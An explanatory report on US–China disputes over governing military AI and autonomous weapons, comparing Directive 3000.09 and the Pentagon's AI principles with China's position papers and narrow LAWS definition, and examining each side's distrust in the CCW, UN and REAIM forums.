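# US–China distrust over military AI: ethics principles, arms control and confidence-building

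## The documents, forums and terms behind the dispute

The United States and China disagree about how to govern military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The United States publishes ethical principles for its own forces and resists a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. China says it supports a ban but defines autonomous weapons so narrowly that few would fall under it. Each government tends to treat the other's position as a tactic.

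### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Navies have had such weapons for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association cites the US Navy's Aegis system and Israel's Iron Dome as examples. Aegis connects a warship's radar to its missile launchers. Ordinarily, the crew decides what to shoot at. If more missiles come in than the crew can handle, officers can switch on an automatic mode, in which the computer uses criteria they set beforehand to decide which radar tracks are threats, then fires. An officer can still stop it. The association says autonomous engagement is usually the last option in such systems.

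An autonomous weapon differs from an ordinary guided missile in who or what picks the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out the US rules. It defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has chosen the individual target or a specific group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A drone sent against that formation is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same drone would be autonomous if sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model, because a type of target is not a specific group.

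Diplomats at the United Nations talks in Geneva have never agreed on what the term lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, covers. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe two of the arguments from 2025. Most states wanted to drop the word "lethal", because the rules might otherwise not cover a weapon that only injures people or damages property. The United States and China both insisted on keeping it, as did Israel and Russia. States also argued over whether a weapon must identify targets, as well as select and engage them, to count as LAWS. Bruun and colleagues see both arguments as a disagreement about which weapons a future agreement would not cover. China's own definition would include even fewer weapons.

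### Four kinds of commitment

Much of the dispute concerns the form a promise should take. A national principle binds only the people who work for the government or ministry that adopted it. Dropping it may cause trouble at home, with legislators or the press, but no foreign state has a legal ground for complaint. In 2023, for example, the Department of Defense replaced the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 with a new one approved by the deputy secretary.

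A political declaration is a public commitment by several states that has no legal force. The main example here is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department published in November 2023. A government that endorses a declaration and later ignores it damages its reputation, but a new government that never liked the declaration may not mind that damage.

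Confidence-building measures are usually voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, that make a rival's conduct clearer without limiting its weapons. They commit only the governments that set them up, often just two, and any government can stop taking part immediately. The other side then has less information and may take the silence as a warning.

A treaty legally binds every state that ratifies it, even when governments change. Leaving usually requires formal notice and a waiting period, during which the other parties can protest or prepare. The United States gave six months' notice before withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. China was still criticizing "a certain country" for both withdrawals in the arms control white paper its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in November 2025.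 This suggests that leaving a treaty can do lasting diplomatic damage, though the prospect of it did not prevent either withdrawal.

### The American documents

In February 2020, the Department of Defense adopted five principles for its use of AI in and out of combat. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had spent 15 months developing them, according to the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020).

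- Responsible: personnel use judgment and care, and remain answerable for what the AI does. An officer cannot pass the blame to the software.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias, such as a recognition system that makes more mistakes about one group of people than about another.
- Traceable: the people who work with a system understand how it was built and how it operates, and can audit its data, design and documentation.
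- Reliable: each system has a defined use, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for that use throughout its life.
- Governable: a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage it or switch it off if it misbehaves.

Directive 3000.09 applies these principles to weapons. Its core rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 text, like the previous version, does not explain "appropriate levels". The rule does not require a person to approve each shot, and the directive does not ban any category of weapon outright.

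The department instead requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, for which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that government lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that it will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request an operator's input.

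One exemption from this review covers operator-supervised systems, such as Aegis, that defend a crewed ship or a base against a sudden or massed attack by firing at incoming objects, not people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive is also limited in scope, since it excludes mines and cyber capabilities and applies only to the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it therefore does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes abroad. The department has since taken the name Department of War, and in January 2026 its secretary ordered it to become an "AI-first" force, as Courtney (2026) recounts in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*.

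### The Chinese documents

China's main texts are diplomatic papers addressed to all countries. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted the first one on military AI in December 2021 to a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the Geneva talks on LAWS take place. *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (Zhao, 2021) described the paper as the first proposal of its kind under that convention.

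China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) has eight headings. On strategic security, China asks countries, "especially major countries", not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. On military policy, it asks them never to use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. On law and ethics, it calls for compliance with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and an effort to reduce civilian losses. On technological security, it says that weapon systems "must be under human control" and that states should try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. Chinese diplomats have since repeated this sentence more than any other in the paper. China then calls for self-restraint in research, trained operators and human responsibility for outcomes. On risk management, it wants stricter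 rules where the danger is greater and steps against proliferation. Under the last two headings, it asks for a universal international regime based on broad consensus and an end to "man-made barriers" in science and technology.

Parts of the Chinese paper are close to the American principles. Both governments want people to remain responsible and want reliable systems that can be stopped. But the five American principles cover only how one department handles its own tools, while much of the Chinese paper is about how states treat each other. The Chinese paper sets out no approval procedure and does not mention the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

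Several later papers build on it. China's working paper on LAWS (2022) deals with the weapons themselves. That November, the government took China's position paper on the ethical governance of AI (2022), which is mostly about civilian technology, to another CCW meeting. In it, China asks governments to require developers to keep AI under human control and make it traceable and predictable. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a single sentence on military use, which calls for a "prudent and responsible attitude". It also supports talks on an AI institution within the UN framework.

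*Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, returns to military AI as its main subject. It promotes a "people-centered approach" and repeats the appeal against absolute advantage. In its November 2025 white paper, China says it will not join an AI arms race and will go on developing military AI according to its defence needs. It also rejects rules written by "certain country blocs" as a substitute for universal ones. In June 2026, Ambassador Shen Jian told a UN meeting that weapon systems should remain under human control at all times and that the military use of AI was an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

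### The forums

States discuss these questions in several places at once, and the rules of each place affect what can come out of it.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 states parties | Consensus | Protocols that bind the states that accept them |
| Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS | Any CCW party, with observers | Consensus | Recommendations to the CCW's parties |
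| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states | Vote | Resolutions, which do not bind states |
| REAIM summits | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society, by invitation | No vote; each government endorses the outcome or stays out | Declarations without legal force |

The CCW restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, and parties choose which ones to accept. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* shows that in March 2025, 99 of the 128 parties had accepted the fifth protocol, on explosive remnants of war. A new protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore leave some parties unbound.

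The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the work on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2017. For 2024–26, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked it to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether the result should be legally binding. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the group agreed on basic elements in September 2026. The CCW's review conference was to take the next step in November, but it closed without opening treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, attributes this outcome to the consensus rule. The main argument for the forum is that the United States, China and Russia are all parties, though any one of them can stop a decision, which is the main argument against it.

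No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Russia were among the six, and either could have blocked the same text in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Even so, Bruun and colleagues found that most states preferred the CCW for the time being. They also point to a third route, outside the UN, which states took for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

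REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. It covers military AI in general, including uses that involve no autonomous weapon, such as intelligence analysis and decision support. Governments can decline to join the closing declaration, as the United States and China both did at A Coruña in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

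### The security dilemma

In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, a rival cannot tell this from preparation for an attack and arms in turn, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when the attacker has the advantage and weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. Military AI plausibly comes close to meeting the condition about appearance, since an outsider looking at a drone or a ship cannot see what its software will do. As for the attacker's advantage, influential people in both countries have at least said that being ahead in AI could decide a war. When the Pentagon presented its five principles in 2020, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the head of its AI centre, said that the first nation to master AI would prevail on future battlefields. According to the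 Chinese association's 2019 paper, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, expected a lead in AI to turn quickly into an overwhelming battlefield advantage. A government that believes this has reason to discount even a rival's sincere reassurances, because wrongly trusting them could mean defeat.

### Timeline

- November 2012: The US Department of Defense issues the first version of Directive 3000.09.
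- 2017: The GGE takes over the discussion of LAWS under the CCW.
- February 2020: The Department of Defense adopts its five AI principles.
- December 2021: China submits its position paper on military AI to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference.
- January 2023: The Department of Defense issues the revised Directive 3000.09.
- November 2023: The US State Department publishes the Political Declaration on military AI.
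- November 2024: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirm that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- January 2026: The US Secretary of War orders the department to become an "AI-first" force.
- February 2026: The third REAIM summit meets in A Coruña.
- November 2026: The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ends without opening treaty negotiations.

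## Why Chinese officers and scholars distrust American AI principles

In April 2022 the American analyst Ryan Fedasiuk reported that retired Chinese military leaders saw the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, and its wider talk of "responsible AI", as "bad-faith efforts to skirt multilateral negotiations" on autonomous weapons. His article, *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers*, appeared in *Foreign Policy*, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, reposted part of it.

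This account rests on very little evidence, since Fedasiuk had spoken with retired Chinese leaders "on a handful of occasions" over the previous six months. The phrase "bad-faith" comes from Fedasiuk's summary, so the officers may have put it more mildly or more harshly. Retired officers can be franker than serving ones, but they do not speak for the PLA, and the few who meet American analysts may not be typical.

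Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) published an argument close to theirs a year later in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a report on trends in AI security governance from Tsinghua University in Beijing. They wrote that the United States and Europe use "soft rules" as a tool for building their own advantage. Their best example comes from the Geneva talks of July 2022, where Argentina and nine other countries presented a roadmap towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, while the United States and its allies submitted a paper on principles and good practices. By Zhu and Su's account, the allies held that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, that people controlled the current ones and that better technology would reduce the remaining risks. A weapon that met the relevant rules from development through to use would count as good practice, and no country would have to give up such weapons.

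### Rules that their author interprets

An institution that writes its own principles also decides what counts as following them. Pentagon officials approve the Pentagon's weapons under a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not specify what level is appropriate.

Chinese scholars have noticed that American restraint can be conditional. Zhu Rongsheng (2021), in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, an earlier Tsinghua report on military AI and US–China cooperation, cites a 2016 remark by Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense. Work said that the United States would not hand lethal decisions to machines, but would have to reconsider if rivals, especially China and Russia, proved more willing to do so. The remark is ordinary for a defence official, but a Chinese officer who reads it learns that American restraint depends on what Americans believe about China.

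Zhu's second example concerns nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Shanahan promised in 2019 that humans would keep control of the decision to launch them. Zhu acknowledges the promise but accuses the US military of deliberately avoiding the related question of how much AI to put into aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs. The report cites American work on AI targeting for the B-2 bomber. The Americans chose the scope of the promise, and it does not cover software that helps the bomber find its target.

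### Who sets the standard

At the first REAIM summit, in 2023, Zhu and Su saw governments losing interest in limits on equipment and turning to rules about conduct. They offered three possible reasons. Nobody has defined the equipment well enough to limit it. Technically strong states may want to secure their lead before anyone agrees to limits. And whoever first develops the vocabulary and technical tools of "responsible AI" will find it easier to shape the international rules.

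Zhu and Su had a civilian precedent in mind. In 2019 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies and do not include China, adopted AI principles. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, presented them as the shared values of the United States and like-minded democracies. The G20, which includes China, then adopted them. Zhu and Su concluded that Washington had written its own values into a text that China later had to accept.

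American writers have given this suspicion some support. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), an article from the Pentagon's news service, described the United States as "leading global efforts to build strong norms". CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (spring 2023) called the Political Declaration a "unilateral statement" and suggested that Washington work with its closest allies to broaden it. A Chinese reader would recognize this group of allies as the "small circle" that Beijing complains about.

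The two countries also compete to look responsible. In May 2026 CNAS (2026) argued for talks with China on military AI partly because, if China walked out, "Washington looks responsible while Beijing looks recalcitrant". According to Geopolitechs's summary of an article written after the A Coruña summit, *Beijing Daily* reporter Jin Liang accused the United States of posing as a "responsible user of AI" while avoiding real constraints, so that the pressure falls on its competitors. Jin also objected that vague terms such as "responsible use" do nothing to offset the advantage of the countries that moved first.

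### Export controls and the race to win

The United States presented its principles to China while trying to slow China's technological progress. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, sees this as central to the problem. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) describes the rivalry over AI as a security dilemma, a concept the political scientist John Herz proposed in 1950.

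Xiao points out that no binding treaty governs the technology and that neither government is sure of the other's intentions. In its AI Action Plan, the US government speaks of "winning the AI race". It has also widened its definition of national security, screened foreign investment more strictly, tightened export controls and put Chinese firms on the Entity List, its register of foreign companies that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. Xiao writes that these steps look to Beijing like an effort to contain China's AI, preserve American hegemony and deny China a legitimate right to technological progress.

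Developers need advanced chips to train large AI models, and Washington has justified its chip controls partly by the military uses of those models. A Chinese planner who believes that the United States wants a permanent lead will suspect that its ethical standards for weapons serve the same end. An American official may see no connection, since different departments handle chip controls and weapons ethics. In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, an article on AI in American military strategy, Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024) say the strategy's purpose is victory in great-power competition. They expect other countries to respond in kind and advise China to prepare.

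The United States imposed its first sweeping controls on AI chips in October 2022, six months after Fedasiuk's article. The retired officers must therefore have formed their view on other grounds, perhaps including earlier restrictions on Chinese companies.

Xiao's account also differs from the officers' in its policy implications. In a security dilemma, two frightened governments can produce the spiral without either acting in bad faith, and better information should calm it. If the officers are right that the principles are a ruse, more reassurance from Washington will look like part of the ruse. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University takes a position between the two. Qi argues that the rivalry is worse than a simple security dilemma because both countries hope to use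 AI to change the balance in their own favour. That seems closer to how both militaries talk, and if Qi is right, reassurance can achieve less.

### Why openness may cost China more

American officials like to contrast their published procedures with China's silence. During the 2023 summit, a senior Pentagon official told the news site *Defense One* that neither China nor Russia had publicly described how it ensures its military AI is safe and reliable. Zhu and Su thought this unfair. They replied that the United States naturally writes rules faster than other countries, including its allies, because it has better technology, more experience managing it and more combat use to learn from.

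The grievance rests on a strategic argument that openness about weapons testing favors the stronger military. That military loses little by describing its tests, because the description mostly advertises its strength, whereas a weaker military would reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that Chinese experts themselves worry about the PLA's weak standards and its testing and evaluation practices.

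The stakes are higher with nuclear forces. Qi warns that AI-assisted reconnaissance could let the stronger side find and strike the other's nuclear weapons, and that the weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons before they were destroyed. A government that fears this has reason to reveal as little as possible about how its forces hide, detect threats or make decisions.

The argument justifies withholding test results much better than it justifies withholding procedures. A foreign reader can learn from Directive 3000.09 which officials must approve a weapon and what they have to check, but not how often the weapon fails. China could publish something similar with little harm to its military position. Chinese officials would also find it awkward to give weakness as their reason for secrecy. Li Chijiang, the Foreign Ministry official who led the delegation to A Coruña, called China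 "a major artificial intelligence power" there and promised that it would "maintain policy transparency", according to Geopolitechs' translation of the ministry's readout.

### Official, semi-official and private voices

In public, Chinese officials complain in more general terms. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) quotes two Chinese government papers. The 2021 position paper on military AI referred to "ideological lines" and "overstretching the notion of national security", and the 2022 paper on AI ethics opposed "exclusive groups" and malicious obstruction of other countries' technology. Neither government paper names the United States. Li was equally general at A Coruña, where he urged all countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage".

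The Ministry of National Defense came closer to naming the United States as its target in March 2026, when a journalist asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that Jiang called for human control over all relevant weapon systems. He also opposed using AI to seek absolute military dominance, according to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*. These are objections to American power and conduct, not the more personal accusation that the Pentagon's principles are a dodge.

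Scholars and newspapers go further than the ministries. Neither group is fully independent, since the Tsinghua centre does research for the Foreign Ministry and *Beijing Daily* belongs to the city's Communist Party committee. Still, treating every such text as a government position would go too far. Su Shi, for example, was an undergraduate at a school of civil engineering when the 2023 Tsinghua report came out.

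The scholars also disagree with one another. Qi considers China's positions "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit" with the American principles, and credits Directive 3000.09 with institutionalizing restraint. In 2021 Zhu Rongsheng listed the Pentagon's principles among the documents that the two governments could usefully explain to each other. The same report described American export policy as more muddled than cunning. The Commerce Department had considered controlling AI technologies as a category, but American industry objected. In September 2021 an official refused to give Congress a list that was already three years late.

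A review from within the PLA's university system is more respectful than Fedasiuk's account would suggest. In *自主武器如何变革未来战争*, Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019) of the National University of Defense Technology reviewed *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons that they had helped translate into Chinese. Its author, Paul Scharre, had led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09. They praised Scharre for caring about humanity as a whole, not only American interests. They also found a "hegemonic" tint in the book, for instance in his prediction that "rogue states" would ignore any arms control agreement, but they did not treat the directive as a trick. They repeated Scharre's explanation that progress in Geneva was slow because states cannot agree on definitions, the technology is still uncertain, and every government is looking after its own interests. They wrote the review before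 the Pentagon adopted its five principles, so it does not show what they thought of those.

The bluntest remarks came from a senior PLA officer who spoke anonymously to the *South China Morning Post* in June 2024 at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly security conference in Singapore. *Can US and China overcome mutual mistrust to agree rules* reports that the officer accused the United States of putting AI into its weapons "as quickly and extensively as possible" and so bringing more risks to the world. The officer asked what would happen if the United States used AI in nuclear weapon systems, then promoted China's work through the UN and its Global AI Governance Initiative. The remarks sound like a government message, even though the officer was not named. They also concern the speed of American deployment, so they only indirectly support the retired officers' theory about the principles.

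### How well the suspicion fits the record

The simplest version of the theory cannot be right, because the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 before there were any CCW talks on autonomous weapons to get around. The directive is dated 21 November 2012. Zhu Rongsheng, Qiao and Su (2023), in *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, write that states began debating autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014 and set up the expert group in 2016. There was pressure for a ban in 2012, however. Zhu Qichao and Long date the founding of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, to that year.

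The United States also had selfish reasons to write such rules. Zhu Qichao and Long retell two accidents from Scharre's book. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who trusted their automated system too little, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people aboard. In 2003 an American Patriot battery in Iraq, whose crew trusted theirs too much, shot down an allied Tornado jet after mistaking it for a missile. Any military would want to prevent both mistakes, regardless of the diplomacy in Geneva. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* (2019), the advisory text behind the Pentagon's five principles, includes deterring war, protecting national security and making AI safe and robust among its aims. Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement*, a University of Pennsylvania profile of the former Pentagon adviser Michael Horowitz, likewise describes the Political Declaration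 as guidance on using AI "ethically, responsibly, and effectively".

When the Pentagon adopted its principles in 2020, the United States and China already shared a set of guidelines on autonomous weapons. Both had accepted them in Geneva in 2019, SCMP reported, and under them humans remain responsible for the weapons' use. The shift from equipment to conduct also had support from outside the United States. By Zhu and Su's own account, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, endorsed it at the 2023 summit. Jin admits that distrust also suits China's interests, because China is catching up in military AI and wants to keep its freedom to develop and deploy it.

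The later documents give the suspicion more support. The State Department first proposed the Political Declaration in February 2023. *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), from the Arms Control Association, an American group, judged the proposal inadequate and traced its motivation to the expert group's deliberations. Before the declaration, the United States and its allies had answered a proposed ban with a paper on good practices. A government that sincerely believed existing law was sufficient might have done the same, so neither episode settles the motive. But the retired officers were right that the principles and the treaty talks were connected.

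## Why American officials and analysts distrust China's call for a ban

In May 2022, a month after Fedasiuk's article, Gregory Allen made the opposite complaint in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that the Pentagon had twice asked the PLA to discuss the risks of military AI, and that the PLA had refused both times to put the subject on the agenda.

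American distrust dates back to the ban China proposed in 2018. Critics say China defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that no military, including its own, would have to give anything up.

### The 2018 proposal

At the end of a week of GGE talks in Geneva, on 13 April 2018, China's delegation called for a new CCW protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When campaigners asked what the ban would cover, *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) records, the answer was that China supported a ban on use but not on development or production. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Mary Wareham coordinated, still added China to its list of states in favour of a ban, 26 in all. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel rejected any new law.

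A state that accepts only a ban on use can still design, test and stockpile the weapon. Its rivals then have to trust it not to use the weapon in a war, and they will probably prepare in case it does.

Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, noticed that the delegation had gone further than the position paper China submitted a few days earlier. In 2016 China had supported a binding protocol in writing. The 2018 paper dropped that support and asked only for "full consideration" of how general legal norms apply. (Allen describes both papers as supporting a ban on use. Elsa Kania, an analyst at CNAS, quotes from them and is probably the safer guide.) The 2018 paper also gave lethal autonomous weapons five characteristics:

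- Lethality: the weapon carries a large enough charge to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task". A person who steps in at any stage arguably takes the weapon out of the category.
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
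- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

Some of the characteristics in China's definition describe weapons that nobody seems to want. Kania pointed out in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) that no military appears interested in a weapon its own operators cannot stop. An enemy could also manipulate a weapon that keeps learning in combat, by feeding it misleading experience. A weapon that kills regardless of target already violates the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, so a ban on indiscriminate weapons would add little to existing law.

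### Three weapons against the five criteria

China's 2022 working paper states that its proposed ban applies only to weapons that have all five characteristics. Three plausible weapons would fall outside the ban.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives into it. The one in this example searches for a type of air-defence radar and has no radio link after launch. The drone swarm divides up an area, finds enemy vehicles and attacks them without human approval, but its operator can recall it. The ship's defence system, like Aegis in automatic mode, shoots down incoming missiles while an officer watches.

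| Criterion | Loitering munition, no radio link | Drone swarm with recall | Ship's defence system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Arguably, after launch | Doubtful, since an operator can intervene | No, the crew sets the rules and supervises |
| Impossible to stop | Yes | No | No |
| Indiscriminate | No, it looks for radars | No, it looks for military vehicles | No, it fires at incoming missiles |
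| Evolution | No, its software is fixed | Possibly | No |
| Banned? | No | No | No |

The swarm falls outside the ban only because it has a recall command, even if it learns in flight and often mistakes buses for troop carriers. It is unclear from China's wording whether the ban would apply once an enemy jams the radio link and the command stops working. The phrase "impossibility for termination" seems to refer to the weapon's design, in which case a swarm that nobody can recall because of jamming would still be legal.

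The munition comes closest to the ban, so it is worth making it worse. Take away its ability to recognize radars and let it attack anything warm. It now meets four of the criteria: it is lethal, autonomous, unstoppable and indiscriminate. China's ban would still not cover it, because it does not learn. (Existing law would prohibit such attacks anyway.)

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is far broader than China's. Directive 3000.09 covers even the original munition, because it is set to attack a type of radar rather than a specific target, and senior officials would have to approve it. The directive would not ban the munition either, but American critics can fairly say that their own government at least classifies it as an autonomous weapon.

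### Whether the 2022 paper widened the ban

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. It defines unacceptable weapons as those with "all of the five characteristics", in almost the same words China used in 2018. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, as long as they are always under human control, people can suspend them at any time and they comply with international humanitarian law.

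Many weapons fit neither category. The loitering munition without a radio link lacks two of the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako takes the permissive view that any weapon without all five characteristics is allowed with "appropriate" human involvement. China's position could also be read more strictly, to mean that no country should field a weapon its operators cannot suspend. That would fit China's frequent statements that weapons must be under human control.

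Even the stricter reading would not produce a wider treaty, because the paper says countries should decide on their own measures for acceptable weapons "based on their own national situation". This is close to the American arrangement that Zhu and Su criticized, in which each military writes its own rules and judges its own compliance.

The paper may have widened the ban in one respect, because it refers to prohibiting "such weapons systems" and not only their use. But its model is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits using or transferring those weapons and does not mention developing them. The paper also says the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon "include but [are] not limited to" the five. If states added a sixth and still banned only weapons that had all of them, the ban would become narrower.

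The draft that the GGE discussed in 2026 would prohibit any system that meets even one of its criteria. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session that opened on 31 August, Nigeria's delegate summarizes the prohibitions as covering systems that are inherently indiscriminate, systems whose effects people cannot sufficiently anticipate and limit, and systems that otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. The munition that attacks anything warm would therefore be illegal under the draft but fall outside the Chinese ban.

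Mako found that China kept the same threshold through the 2025 talks. China's *Working paper* (November 2025) contains general principles but no new definition, although in 2022 China had encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution.

China also wants agreement on the definition before negotiations start. In 2016, *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* called definition and scope "the precondition and basis" for discussing anything else. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supported a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and asked for consensus on characteristics and scope first. This is probably the strongest argument for reading the position as a tactic, because a government that insists on agreeing a definition first, and offers one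 that few others will accept, can support a treaty for years without having to negotiate it.

### What the PLA says it is building

The PLA's definition is much broader than the one China's diplomats used in Geneva. Since 2011, its official dictionary of military terms has defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. All three weapons in the example might qualify, depending on their software. The diplomats therefore had a Chinese term available for the broader category. Kania concluded that China's diplomats and its military might not share the same concept of these weapons.

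China's published military plans give critics further grounds for distrust. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up "military intelligentization", the spread of AI through weapons, command and operations. The 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligentized" warfare was on the horizon and warned of a growing technological gap that threatened China's security. Kania attributes the effort partly to fear of falling behind the United States, which Chinese strategists often call the "powerful adversary".

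By 2020 China's programmes ranged from old tanks that the army had converted to run by remote control, or with some autonomy, to a classified project for AI-enabled submarines. A Chinese shipbuilder had shown an uncrewed warship, the JARI, intended for the navy and for export. A senior missile designer at CASIC, a state arms company, said future cruise missiles would have "a very high level of AI and autonomy". Commanders would be able to direct them in flight, give them more tasks or leave them to find their own way. China's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes missiles that commanders can redirect, so the proposed ban would not cover them, however well they chose targets by themselves.

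In 2020, Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully matched its own dictionary entry. More recent public evidence is mostly about hardware. In September 2025, the PLA paraded uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines through Beijing. Mako wrote in March 2026 that China was developing many of the capabilities its definition leaves out, but did not name a specific weapon.

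The timing of some announcements has not helped China's case. The Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day that China's delegation in Geneva called for a ban. In October 2019 a Chinese delegation told the UN that a binding instrument was necessary to prevent "automated killing by machines". The next month Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, accused Chinese companies of selling drones to Middle Eastern buyers and advertising them as fully autonomous, even for targeted strikes. Kania thought Esper was probably referring to a product of the company Ziyan.

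Such exports show how little China's promise covers. A drone that its owner can call back is not a lethal autonomous weapon by China's definition, so selling one does not break the promise. Advertisements can also exaggerate what a drone can do. Allen is therefore only partly right to treat these exports as a gap between words and actions.

The theory that China's call for a ban is a tactic also draws on PLA writing about "legal warfare", which discusses using law to restrict an opponent and undermine its legitimacy. Kania raised the possibility that China might support a ban to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about killer robots and can make more trouble for their governments. No Chinese document on the subject confirms this.

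### Allen's argument about the PLA

Allen was more concerned about accidents than about the definition. For example, an AI-enabled Chinese warning system might wrongly report an American surprise attack, and China might then start a war believing it was retaliating. Careful testing of American systems would not prevent this. Allen wanted the two militaries to discuss the danger directly.

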